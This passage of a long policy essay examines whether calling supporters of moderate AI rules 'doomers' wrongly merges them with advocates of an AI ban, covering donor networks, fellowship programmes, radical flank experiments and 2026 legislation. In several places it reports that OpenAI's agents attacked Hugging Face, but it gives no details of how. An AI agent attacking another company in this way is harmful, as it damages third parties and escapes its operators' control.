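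Weiss-Blatt also counts hundreds of organisations. People in the field publish their own directory, and *Map of AI Safety v2*, the post announcing its second version, lists 16 categories. These include advocacy, but also blogs, podcasts, career support and capabilities research, which is the work of making AI more powerful and is what ban advocates want to stop. A reader commented under the post that Weiss-Blatt's newsletter had used the map. Like Weiss-Blatt, Campos and Schiff describe a single network, treating these funders as one "philanthropic ecosystem" in their academic chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.

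Later counts are much larger. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network of donors around Moskovitz had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. A blog post, *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, objected that the report was largely about the political spending of Anthropic and people connected with it. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) predicted that well over $100 billion in pledged shares would become available to philanthropy once OpenAI and Anthropic went public. As these totals grow, more of the money comes from building AI, which makes it harder to describe as a fund for stopping AI. Still, Pirate Wires reported that more than 1,200 employees of the two companies had signed a statement urging the White House to slow their employers down, so some of the people who will hold that money want slower development.

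### The fellows in Washington

The best evidence about shared staff is a Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, with nearly $3 million set aside for the first fellows.

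Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing scheme with Senator Josh Hawley, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Federal law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and other groups, including TechCongress, also pay them. The ethics complaint was about Open Philanthropy's ties to companies that Congress might regulate. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, was married to Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

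Horizon replied that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. However, a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that Bordelon found said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

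Lazzaro's *Fortune* article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) said that Open Philanthropy was wielding influence "covertly". That goes too far, since Horizon named fellows and their placements on its website, although readers had to look further to learn who paid. The influence may also last longer than a fellowship. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page addressed to potential donors, every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

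The most direct attempt to shape a law in Bordelon's account involved RAND, a large think tank, rather than Horizon. In April 2023, RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI risk. That month, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to several members of another policy network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the document was not final and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations.

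The email supports the complaint about secrecy. But Alstott proposed licensing, and Bordelon did not report that any fellow was working for a ban. The critics he interviewed feared something close to the opposite of a ban. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, expected licensing to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Both assumed that the companies would go on developing AI. If the network's purpose is to protect the leading companies, as some critics suspect, it can hardly be trying to shut them down.

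### Who receives the grants

Politico returned to the subject late in 2023 with the feature *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. Its figures, Bordelon's figures, and Open Philanthropy's grant page *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) provide an incomplete but useful list of who received the largest donor's money.

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy grants | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|
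| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 | Policy research |
| OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 | Builds frontier models |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.5 million in 2016, $11 million later | Technical research |
| RAND | $5.5 million and $10 million in 2023 | Policy research; its president has recommended licensing |
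| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022, $1.9 million in October 2023 | Research and advocacy on existential risk |

None of these organisations advocates a ban. The last, the Center for AI Safety, is the most useful example for people who see one movement, because it published the 2023 statement on extinction and later backed California's SB 1047. Open Philanthropy called its October 2023 payment to the center an "exit grant", so it was ending its support. But the money was meant to last about a year, so it was still helping to fund the center while legislators debated the bill.

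Open Philanthropy has links to ban advocates, but they are older or smaller. It helped to fund AI Impacts, a research project that MIRI hosted, and by 2020 it had given MIRI several grants, before MIRI began campaigning for a halt. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, got most of its money from other sources. In 2023, before she learned about its cryptocurrency funding, Weiss-Blatt attributed nearly 90 per cent of the institute's funds to Elon Musk.

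Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, is outside the donor network. It once proposed a permanent ban on neural networks above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, with life in prison for violators. Weiss-Blatt herself reported in December 2025 that, unlike much of the rest of the field, it had no funding from EA billionaires. The group had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. Few groups fit the word "doomer" better, but a count based on EA grants would leave Stop AI out.

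Some campaigners for a pause think that EA money works against them. The pause campaigner Holly Elmore wrote that many EA institutions did not want to fund public advocacy for a pause because it could jeopardise their influence. A commenter cited her in *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a forum discussion of Bordelon's report. Elmore has an interest in the question, but her account fits the grants in the table.

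It also fits the views of Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme and sat on Anthropic's board. He argued in *lukeprog's quick takes*, on the EA Forum, that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks comes from years of work behind the scenes rather than "splashy public communications". His examples included government safety institutes, a European code of practice, companies' own safety policies and export controls on chips, but not a pause. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, went further in 2023 and opposed even licensing, because it "looks like picking winners".

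A shared funder is weak evidence of a shared aim, because these donors have funded projects with conflicting aims. Tallinn co-founded the institute behind the pause letter and also invested early in DeepMind. Peter Thiel donated to MIRI's predecessor and was DeepMind's first investor. Open Philanthropy has said in its newsletter that it is an investor in *The Argument*, a magazine about abundance and economic growth.

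Funders may influence which problems people work on more than what they conclude. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, told Politico that her superiors at a Johns Hopkins centre had pressed researchers to concentrate on catastrophic biological risks in order to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the first grant. If Connell is right, funders can push a field to study catastrophic risks, though a researcher who studies them can still conclude that audits are enough.

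### A halt that most want and few expect

Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who writes about industrial economics, makes the most direct claim about the coalition's aims in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published by *Palladium Magazine* in January 2025. He writes that the coalition wants to slow AI research through onerous regulation or forcibly halt it, and that most members find a halt "desirable but impractical to achieve". He includes Pause AI in the coalition, along with policy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety. If he is right, Pause AI and the groups that propose moderate rules want much the same thing and disagree mainly about what they can get.

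He offers no survey or quotations to support the word "most", but at least one senior figure fits the description. Karnofsky wrote publicly in October 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him, though he was less sure that a partial pause would be good. Opponents can fairly cite him because he was directing AI strategy at the movement's largest funder at the time.

The rest of the essay makes the coalition look less like a single movement with a plan. Landau-Taylor says its members have no agreed platform. Some want models to meet safety benchmarks, while others dismiss such tests as "safetywashing". Some support export controls to keep the West ahead of China, while others want conciliation and a treaty. He says the one policy most of them share is slowing AI down somehow to "buy time". He also blames them for speeding AI up, because their warnings helped inspire the founders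 of OpenAI and their donors funded several laboratories.

A group can also prefer a ban without using modest rules to get one. A vegetarian who would like every slaughterhouse closed may campaign for larger cages because she expects to win nothing more, and the cage law would affect farms the same way whoever proposed it. Farmers have more reason to worry if she calls larger cages a first step. MIRI does describe easier AI laws as stepping stones, which is good evidence about its own plan, but neither Landau-Taylor nor Weiss-Blatt shows that the other groups have adopted that plan.

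Weiss-Blatt relies more on what the groups proposed, and writes that they tried to ban AI models that already existed. The example that comes closest is the Center for AI Safety's proposal to prohibit open-source models trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations. This would have covered Llama 2, which Meta had released for download. For a company that gives its models away, this is a ban on a product, though Meta could still have trained the model and kept it private. Her other examples are weaker. The Future of Life Institute asked for strict regulation of the largest models, not a ban. Gladstone AI proposed possible prison sentences for releasing certain models, but as Weiss-Blatt notes, the US government had paid for that plan under a $250,000 contract.

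### What voters should know

Weiss-Blatt's argument for disclosure draws on EA's history. In April 2024 she collected forum posts in which prominent members advised one another to talk to newcomers about global poverty and leave AI for later. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, wrote in 2015 that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". The posts are damaging, and they make it reasonable to ask what else the movement prefers not to advertise. They show that these people kept quiet about their fear of AI, which many of them were announcing in newspapers by 2023, but not that they were hiding a wish for a ban.

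The case for naming funders is strong whatever their aims. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Bordelon that there should be full disclosure of where the Horizon fellows came from. The same applies to newsrooms. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* reports that the Tarbell fellowship, which gets a significant part of its money from Open Philanthropy, pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI at outlets including Bloomberg and *The Guardian*. Readers of their articles could use that information. Calling the journalists doomers would tell those readers less, because the word identifies neither the donor nor any policy the donor supports.

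The movement's opponents have donors too. Nathan Leamer, who complained to the *New York Post* about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism", directs Build American AI, an arm of a political committee whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Shared funding does not prove a shared aim, because Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and that grant does not make Brockman part of the movement Leamer is attacking.

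## The case that the label misdescribes authors of moderate rules

Even if the same donors pay for ban campaigns and for moderate bills, a particular bill may still be a good one. To get from "doomer" to a vote against the bill, a listener has to supply an argument. Applied to Hale, the invented senator whose bill would make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, it goes like this:

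1. Hale thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. People who think so want AI development stopped.
3. So Hale's bill is a step towards stopping it.
4. So legislators should reject the bill.

Opponents seldom write out all four steps, and someone who merely says "doomer" may not have them in mind. Critics of the label object to each step.

### What the author of a rule believes

Hale may not fear a catastrophe at all. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts much of what companies claim for current AI, says that he is not a "doomer". His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* even blames doomers for overselling the technology and so making the companies that build it too powerful. Yet when Senator John Kennedy asked him at a 2023 Senate hearing for his three most important suggestions for AI legislation, Marcus put "preflight checks" first, according to Reletter's *Marcus on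 AI*, a listing of his newsletter, and compared them to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. That agency can keep a drug off the market, so Marcus was asking for something closer to licensing, which is stricter than anything in Hale's bill.

Support for regulation is poor evidence that someone fears human extinction from AI. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes a separate camp of "AI ethics" researchers who also favour regulation but have often dismissed AGI as science fiction or a scam.

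If Hale does fear a catastrophe, her fear may be mild. The first step of the argument is only that she thinks AI "could" cause one, which is also true of a researcher who puts the chance at 5 per cent. The second step is plausible mainly for people who think catastrophe is almost certain. Someone who shows that Hale is worried and then tells voters what Yudkowsky wants is using "doomer" in two different senses.

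### From fear to a halt

The best-known counterexamples to the second step are Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction while their companies were building frontier models. Weiss-Blatt listed Altman among influential doomers in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, and if he belongs there, at least one prominent doomer wants to build AI.

She listed him under "AI Panic Marketing", however, which suggests that the executives don't mean their warnings. The computer scientist Cal Newport made fun of such warnings in *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), which imagined Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing as long as "less cautious" carmakers existed. Insincere warnings would not be evidence about people who do fear a catastrophe, which is a fair reason not to rest the case on executives alone.

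Someone who sincerely fears superintelligence could still decide to build it. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, the blogger Internet of Bugs, who has no sympathy for doomers, described how they reason from the claim that nobody can predict what AI will do to the conclusion that superintelligence "must be made illegal". The blogger then extended that reasoning. No law would reach every country, and nobody could verify compliance, because training a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear test, gives off no radiation. Only another superintelligence could defend people against a hostile one, so "our side" must build it first. Internet of Bugs meant this as an accusation that doomers end up serving Silicon Valley, but it also shows that the same fear can lead people to support either a ban or a race, depending on whether a ban looks enforceable. MIRI thinks a ban is enforceable if governments monitor the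 chips.

In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei said he gets "very angry when people call me a doomer". His father had died of a disease whose cure rate rose from 50 per cent to roughly 95 per cent within the next three or four years, and Amodei said he understood the harm that delay can do. He said he was warning about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down". But he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot" if models moved a few years ahead while the techniques for controlling them stayed the same.

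In September 2026 he published an essay acknowledging that people might lose control of AI and calling on the industry's leaders to slow the pace. Anyone who had predicted from his fears that he would ask for a slowdown was right, but he has not so far asked for a halt.

The second step therefore doesn't hold for everyone, but people who fear a catastrophe are more likely than others to want AI slowed or stopped. It is hard to say how much more likely. For the MIT Technology Review article that Obsolete excerpts, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. He found that they generally favour stronger regulation and worry about the future of laws such as the European Union's AI Act. Their views are better evidence than the executives' because most of them don't run an AI company, but he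 chose them for their prominence and they may not be typical.

Bensinger, who proposed the names for ranges of p(doom), also suggested separate terms for views on policy. According to AISafety.info, "AGI variabilists" and "AGI eventualists" would differ over whether and when to build AGI. A person would need one term from each set to express both the risk estimate and the policy view that "doomer" is supposed to convey by itself.

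### From the author's motive to the rule's effect

A testing bill has the same effect whoever proposes it. A company would run the same tests whether the senator behind the bill feared human extinction or had constituents who lost their savings to scammers who used cloned voices.

Some opponents argue about the effects of regulation without addressing its supporters' motives. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, said in CMSWire's *AI doomers are finally getting some long overdue blowback* that doomers could be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms" by pushing for heavy regulation that only the largest companies could handle. His objection would be just as strong if every supporter of the regulation were optimistic about AI.

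Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies use, answered Amodei with claims about both motive and effect. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, quoted the company as saying that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Anthropic replied that Amodei had advocated a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic. Readers can settle part of this dispute by checking whether the text of such a standard covers small developers and freely available models.

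People disagree about what Amodei wants. Critics had called him a doomer who wants to slow AI down, while Kantrowitz asked him about a charge by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that Amodei wants to control the whole industry. Amodei called Huang's charge "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Both charges might be wrong, but if Amodei did want to control the industry, he wouldn't want it closed.

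### When motives are good evidence

Defenders of the label can reply that the text of a bill never settles everything. Legislators write vague terms, officials interpret them, and sponsors come back with another bill the next year. Knowing what the sponsors want helps predict how officials will interpret the terms and what the next bill will contain.

They are right about vague powers. Suppose Hale's bill let a new office stop any training run it found "unreasonably dangerous". An official who put the chance of extinction at 60 per cent would stop runs that an official who put it at 1 per cent would approve, so companies would have good reason to ask who was going to work there. Even then, it is the officials' beliefs that would matter, and Hale's would matter only if she or her allies chose the officials. Her actual bill gives officials much less to decide, since those who receive incident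 reports have no power to stop anything.

Motives also help predict the next bill if Hale has announced a further aim, as MIRI has. If she hasn't, anyone making the prediction has to rely on what other people in her supposed movement want. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one commenter objected to talk of "a singular AI doomer movement" and expected the growing number of worried people to react in different, partly incompatible ways.

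A stricter bill would also need its own majority, and legislators can vote for reports one year and against licensing the next. If the reports reveal incidents serious enough to justify licensing, some legislators might change their minds, but they would be responding to the evidence, and it would be odd to blame Hale for collecting it.

### Reasons that don't depend on extinction

A rule that makes a ban slightly more likely can still be worth passing. Suppose a testing rule would prevent $2 billion of fraud and cyberattacks, cost companies $500 million, and raise the chance of a later ban from 1 to 2 per cent. If the ban would do $100 billion of damage, the extra percentage point is an expected loss of $1 billion, and the rule still has a net benefit of $500 million. If the rule raised the chance to 4 per cent, the expected loss would be $3 billion and legislators should reject it. An opponent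 who calls the rule a step towards a ban therefore has to say how much more likely it makes a ban, as well as why the ban would be bad.

Internet of Bugs lists many harms that AI already causes, including disinformation, sexual images made without consent, court cases that chatbots invented and errors in facial recognition. These harms support some rules much more strongly than others. A duty to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities would do little for a man arrested because software misidentified his face. It could do more against cyberattacks, which depend more on how capable a model is.

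Reporting duties gained a concrete justification in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the EA Forum, complains that the public might never have learned of the attack if Hugging Face had kept quiet. Even someone who thinks extinction is impossible can accept that as a reason to make companies report such incidents. The writer also says that outside regulation is the only thing that will "slow them down", which opponents of regulation will naturally notice, but the case for reporting doesn't depend on that claim.

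### The argument over the word itself

A LessWrong post that lists reasons not to say "doomer" argues that the word harms people's thinking. The writer borrows the investor Paul Graham's idea that people cannot argue fruitfully about something that has become part of their identity. Someone who says that extinction looks likely on present evidence can change her mind when the evidence changes, but once she identifies as a doomer, changing her mind means leaving a group, and the people who disagree with her become a rival group.

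The writer had assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80 per cent, then polled a few people at a party and found that they defined the word differently. The sample was small, but disagreement is to be expected over a word with so many recorded uses. The post recommends "AI pessimist" or, better, a full description such as "people who think AI is worth worrying about". The writer sees the inconvenience of longer phrases as an advantage because it pushes people to discuss arguments instead of each other.

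One commenter called "doomer" a slur that makes an argument easy to dismiss, and advised against taking anyone who uses it seriously. Others disagreed. One reported that people at Open Philanthropy and in nearby circles in Berkeley often use the word without malice to describe a real cluster of views. Another pointed out that the alternative "AI pessimist" would include Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry who are scathing about predictions of doom. A critic of the doomers argued that a movement spending tens of millions of dollars a year on "a very significant political program" was going to get some name, and said he would rather be rude than inaccurate.

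Calling "doomer" a slur goes too far if the largest funder's own staff use the word among themselves. But voters are more likely to see it in op-eds and official posts, where it is usually an insult. In June 2026, Marcus objected to people using the insult to dismiss valid concerns. He has used the word in a headline himself, but he wrote "AGI-is-nigh doomers", so readers knew which prediction he was attacking.

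People who worry about AI may have made the insult easier to use by quoting their p(doom), the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post addressed to them, warns that quoting this number has become a tribal signal, and that a "pithy" term like "doomer" will easily beat a complicated argument. It advises them to tell a general audience simply that AI is risky.

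### People who accept the name and people who reject both camps

Some people call themselves doomers. Liron Shapira, an investor who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, puts his p(doom) at about 50 per cent. In Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, an interviewer introduced him as someone who "considers himself a doomer". In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira said the label was workable because the idea that AI might kill everybody doesn't strike ordinary people as mad. By his own informal count, about three-quarters nod along when he suggests it.

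Harlan Stewart of MIRI dislikes the word but thinks that fighting it is hopeless. He was more annoyed that Amodei had defined "doomerism" in an essay as the belief that doom is inevitable. "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing," he said. Amodei resents the label himself, yet he applied it to other people in a sense that hardly fits them either.

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, accepts the name with less enthusiasm. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, he wrote that people call him a doomer "derisively (but accurately)". He opposes AI progress, but he had a stroke at 57 and suffers chronic pain, and he hopes AI will find a safer treatment for the abnormal blood vessels in his brain. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026), a blog post of 8 September, describes how a former optimist came to fear that AI would leave people with no economic leverage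 over the state, and that they would gladly let AI make their decisions because it made better ones. Neither essay proposes a law, and a reader who knows that both men are doomers still couldn't predict how either would vote on Hale's bill.

Internet of Bugs rejects both the doomers, whom the blogger divides into true believers and grifters, and the accelerationists, who want superintelligence as soon as possible. The blogger argues that both groups distract people from harms AI is doing now. The blogger still wants providers of advanced AI held accountable, and recommends a statement on "red lines" for AI that covers engineered pandemics as well as disinformation and unemployment.

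The same post names the Center for AI Safety among the groups promoting the argument whose conclusion is that superintelligence should be illegal. Yet the center backed SB 1047, a bill that consisted mainly of moderate rules. So a critic who wants AI companies regulated can also group moderates with ban advocates.

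## Whether ban advocates hurt or help moderate rules

People who worry about AI also disagree about whether ban advocates hurt or help moderate rules. Some think that calls for a halt, above all Yudkowsky's *Time* essay discussing airstrikes, gave opponents quotations to use against any AI rule, so that a senator who only wants audits loses credibility. Others think that open demands for a ban make audits look reasonable, and that opponents would call the senator a doomer whatever ban advocates said. If ban advocacy does reduce moderates' credibility, ban advocates share the blame for the two groups being treated as one.

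### The quarrel among people who fear AI

Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, credits most progress on AI risk to quiet work in government, which puts him close to the view that loud demands do harm. Holly Elmore complains that EA institutions won't fund pause campaigns for fear of losing influence, which suggests that others in EA share the worry.

A blog post by Haldar illustrates how the damage could happen. He began with the airstrikes, then argued that governments enforcing a worldwide moratorium would have to look inside every data centre, require chips that report suspicious training and eventually police all computing, which would mean "no more encryption". Like Andreessen's warning about black helicopters, this objection applies to a ban, not to milder rules. Haldar even praised the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA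 experiments, though he liked that they did it without regulators. But he wrote about "the AI doomers" throughout, and a reader who learned the word from him might distrust the next person called a doomer.

The Substack newsletter thezvi, which follows AI risk closely, takes the other side, writing that "Eliezer Yudkowsky's methods work". It cites Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House who became convinced of existential risk by reading Yudkowsky's latest book and then sponsored a ban.

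Ban advocates don't need to show that they help moderates. MIRI and PauseAI want a halt or a pause, so for them an audit law would be a side benefit. If their campaign lost Hale, the invented senator with the reporting bill, three votes, someone who agrees with MIRI about the danger would be unlikely to give it up, while someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but wants companies to report accidents would regard those votes as a pure loss. Much of the disagreement over tactics is therefore about how dangerous AI is.

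Ben Landau-Taylor, an outside critic of both groups, thinks the warnings will backfire. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* he predicted that a US government convinced that AI will decide humanity's future would develop it for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. His objection applies to anyone who warns about superintelligence, including people who ask only for tests. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", but this may not confirm Landau-Taylor's prediction. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) noted that Trump seemed not to know the technical meaning of the word. He had just told officials to replace "artificial" with "super" in government documents because it sounded better.

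### Experiments on radical flanks

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radicals change support for its moderates. The effect is positive when the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by contrast, and negative when dislike of the radicals spreads to the moderates, a process psychologists call assimilation. Studies of real movements have produced conflicting results, partly because cause and effect are hard to separate. For example, a group may turn to sabotage because the moderates are already winning, and a historian could then mistakenly credit the sabotage for the moderates' success.

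Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem with two online experiments. In one, 1,116 people, recruited in equal numbers from Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about two animal rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics. It wanted either better farm conditions and less meat-eating, or an end to all use of animals for food. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, and rated their support for it.

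The second experiment, which was preregistered, had 1,656 participants and was about the climate movement. It varied one group's goals and tactics. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its activists either marched peacefully or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments and educated the public.

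| What participants read about the other group | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful tactics, modest demands | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Peaceful tactics, radical demands | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical tactics, modest demands | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical tactics, radical demands | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Both increases are small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen participant who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than one who had read about peaceful tactics only about 54 times in 100. The effect did not depend on which party participants identified with. Radical demands had no detectable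 effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

The finding about demands matters most for AI, because ban advocates differ from moderates mainly in what they ask for. MIRI writes books and draft treaties, so its closest match in the table is the group with peaceful tactics and radical demands. Support for the moderates was slightly higher in that case than when both groups were modest, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that MIRI helps Hale by demanding a ban. They also count against the idea that it does her great harm, since with 1,656 participants a loss of five points on the climate scale would probably have shown up.

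Talk of airstrikes is harder to classify. Yudkowsky was demanding action from governments, but some readers thought he was advocating violence, like some of the fictional animal rights activists. On this evidence, his words might make people who only want testing look better if the public sees them as a violent tactic. A group that blocked the entrance to an AI company's office would be even more like the radicals in the experiment.

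Support for a moderate group is also different from support for a bill. Simpson and colleagues also asked participants about eating less meat and about climate policy. Radical tactics did not change people's answers on animal rights issues or lower their support for climate policies. Hale might become slightly more popular next to a group of saboteurs without her bill gaining any support. The saboteurs and the ban advocates would lose much more support than she gained. In the animal rights experiment, making a radical demand cut a group's average support from 4.46 to 2.53, a drop about eight times the size of the moderates' gain from radical tactics.

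### How a label could reverse the effect

Simpson and colleagues expected the effect to shrink, and in extreme cases to turn negative, if a movement's opponents convince the public that its radicals and moderates are a single group, which is a good description of merging. They added that this could happen even if the claim is inaccurate. They also expected a stronger positive effect if moderates publicly dissociate themselves from the radicals, which the moderate groups in the experiments never did.

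Timing may matter too. Participants read about both groups within a few minutes, which makes a contrast easy to see. A voter who heard about airstrikes in 2023 and about Hale's bill two years later may remember only that both concerned AI killing people. There is slight evidence of this kind of assimilation in the climate data. Part of the benefit came from participants' impression that other people supported the moderates, and once the researchers controlled for it, the remaining effect of radical tactics was negative.

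Ban advocacy could therefore help Hale with some voters and hurt her with others. A voter who reads her bill next to MIRI's treaty will see that her bill would require reports, while the treaty would impose a worldwide halt. Someone who only hears an advertisement about "Hale's doomer bill" can't make that comparison. Neither experiment included an opponent who gave both groups the same name, so the results don't show how much support Hale would lose if an opponent did this.

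Hale could try to protect herself by attacking MIRI, but that would hurt her if she needs its researchers to explain a technical clause or needs the votes of colleagues who admire them.

### Whether opponents needed ban advocates

Defenders of ban advocacy say that opponents would have insulted moderates anyway. The best proof would be a record of people calling moderates doomers before the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article made ban advocacy famous. Weiss-Blatt's April 2023 article appeared a few weeks too late to count, but it already listed Sam Altman as a doomer, so the word spread beyond ban advocates almost at once. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the sudden interest in AI might have led people to use the insult even without Yudkowsky.

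The movement's lack of a settled name may have helped the word "doomer" to stick. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, most people in the coalition first called themselves "AI safety" advocates, then switched to "AI alignment" when people with smaller worries adopted the older name, and then lost that name too. Yudkowsky proposed "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which did not catch on. Their opponents' name was then the only one that most people understood. If this account is right, a movement that asked only for audits might have had the same trouble.

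The word's targets are better evidence than the dates. Andreessen used it for AI ethicists and for people who fear unemployment, and ban advocates did nothing to provoke those insults. Opponents of AI rules would probably have given Hale an insulting label even if nobody had called for a ban.

They would have had more trouble saying that she wants to shut AI down. The defenders are right that naming someone a doomer doesn't require ban advocates, but association and equation, the more serious charges, require somebody who really does want a ban, and preferably a quotation. Andreessen could not have compiled his list of demands, which ran from a ban to airstrikes, without Yudkowsky. Opponents of a reporting bill can use MIRI's remark about "stepping stones" in the same way.

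Some opponents dismiss every kind of rule without mentioning a ban. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people building the technology (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, 2026). That objection does not depend on anything MIRI has proposed. Trump called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX" after Amodei, Altman and Musk had endorsed a slower pace (MeriTalk, *Rep. Casar*, 2026). These examples are imperfect because the plan for a ban bill was already public, but neither man relied on it to reject milder measures.

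### The book's reception in Congress

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller in 2025. They argued that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would very probably kill everyone. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, dismissed the book in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* as "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress". His description is fair, since MIRI does want to outlaw such progress. A year later, according to thezvi, he welcomed a Federal Trade Commission investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, so the book had evidently not turned him against every kind of oversight.

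Casar himself began with a moderate request. Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), dated 10 August, reported that he led 28 members of Congress in asking OpenAI to disclose more about its agents' attack on Hugging Face the month before. By early September, he and Senator Bernie Sanders were planning a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders's announcement also cited the attack, and that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

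They published the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit any AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could disempower humanity, and would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Casar said he was not asking for a halt to all AI. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* (2026), from Sen. Sanders' office, describes an agency that would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Evading the bill's prohibitions could bring up to 20 years in prison. Like the pause letter, the bill combines a halt with monitoring that a moderate might want.

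An opponent of Hale's reporting bill can now point to a congressman who asked for disclosure in August and a ban in September. He is a fair example of someone who wanted both. But the attack came before both requests, and Sanders cited it as a reason for the ban, so the disclosure letter may not have led to the request for a ban.

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, is the best example for people who think ban advocates help. According to his office's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, he developed his bill in consultation with Soares. He also held up the book at a hearing and recommended it. Yet his bill concerns research, and he considers a pause unlikely. Soares, a ban advocate, therefore helped with a bill milder than most moderate rules, but his involvement also made it easy for critics to associate the bill with ban advocates. The book can hardly explain Sherman's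 concern, because he gave a speech about such risks in 2007.
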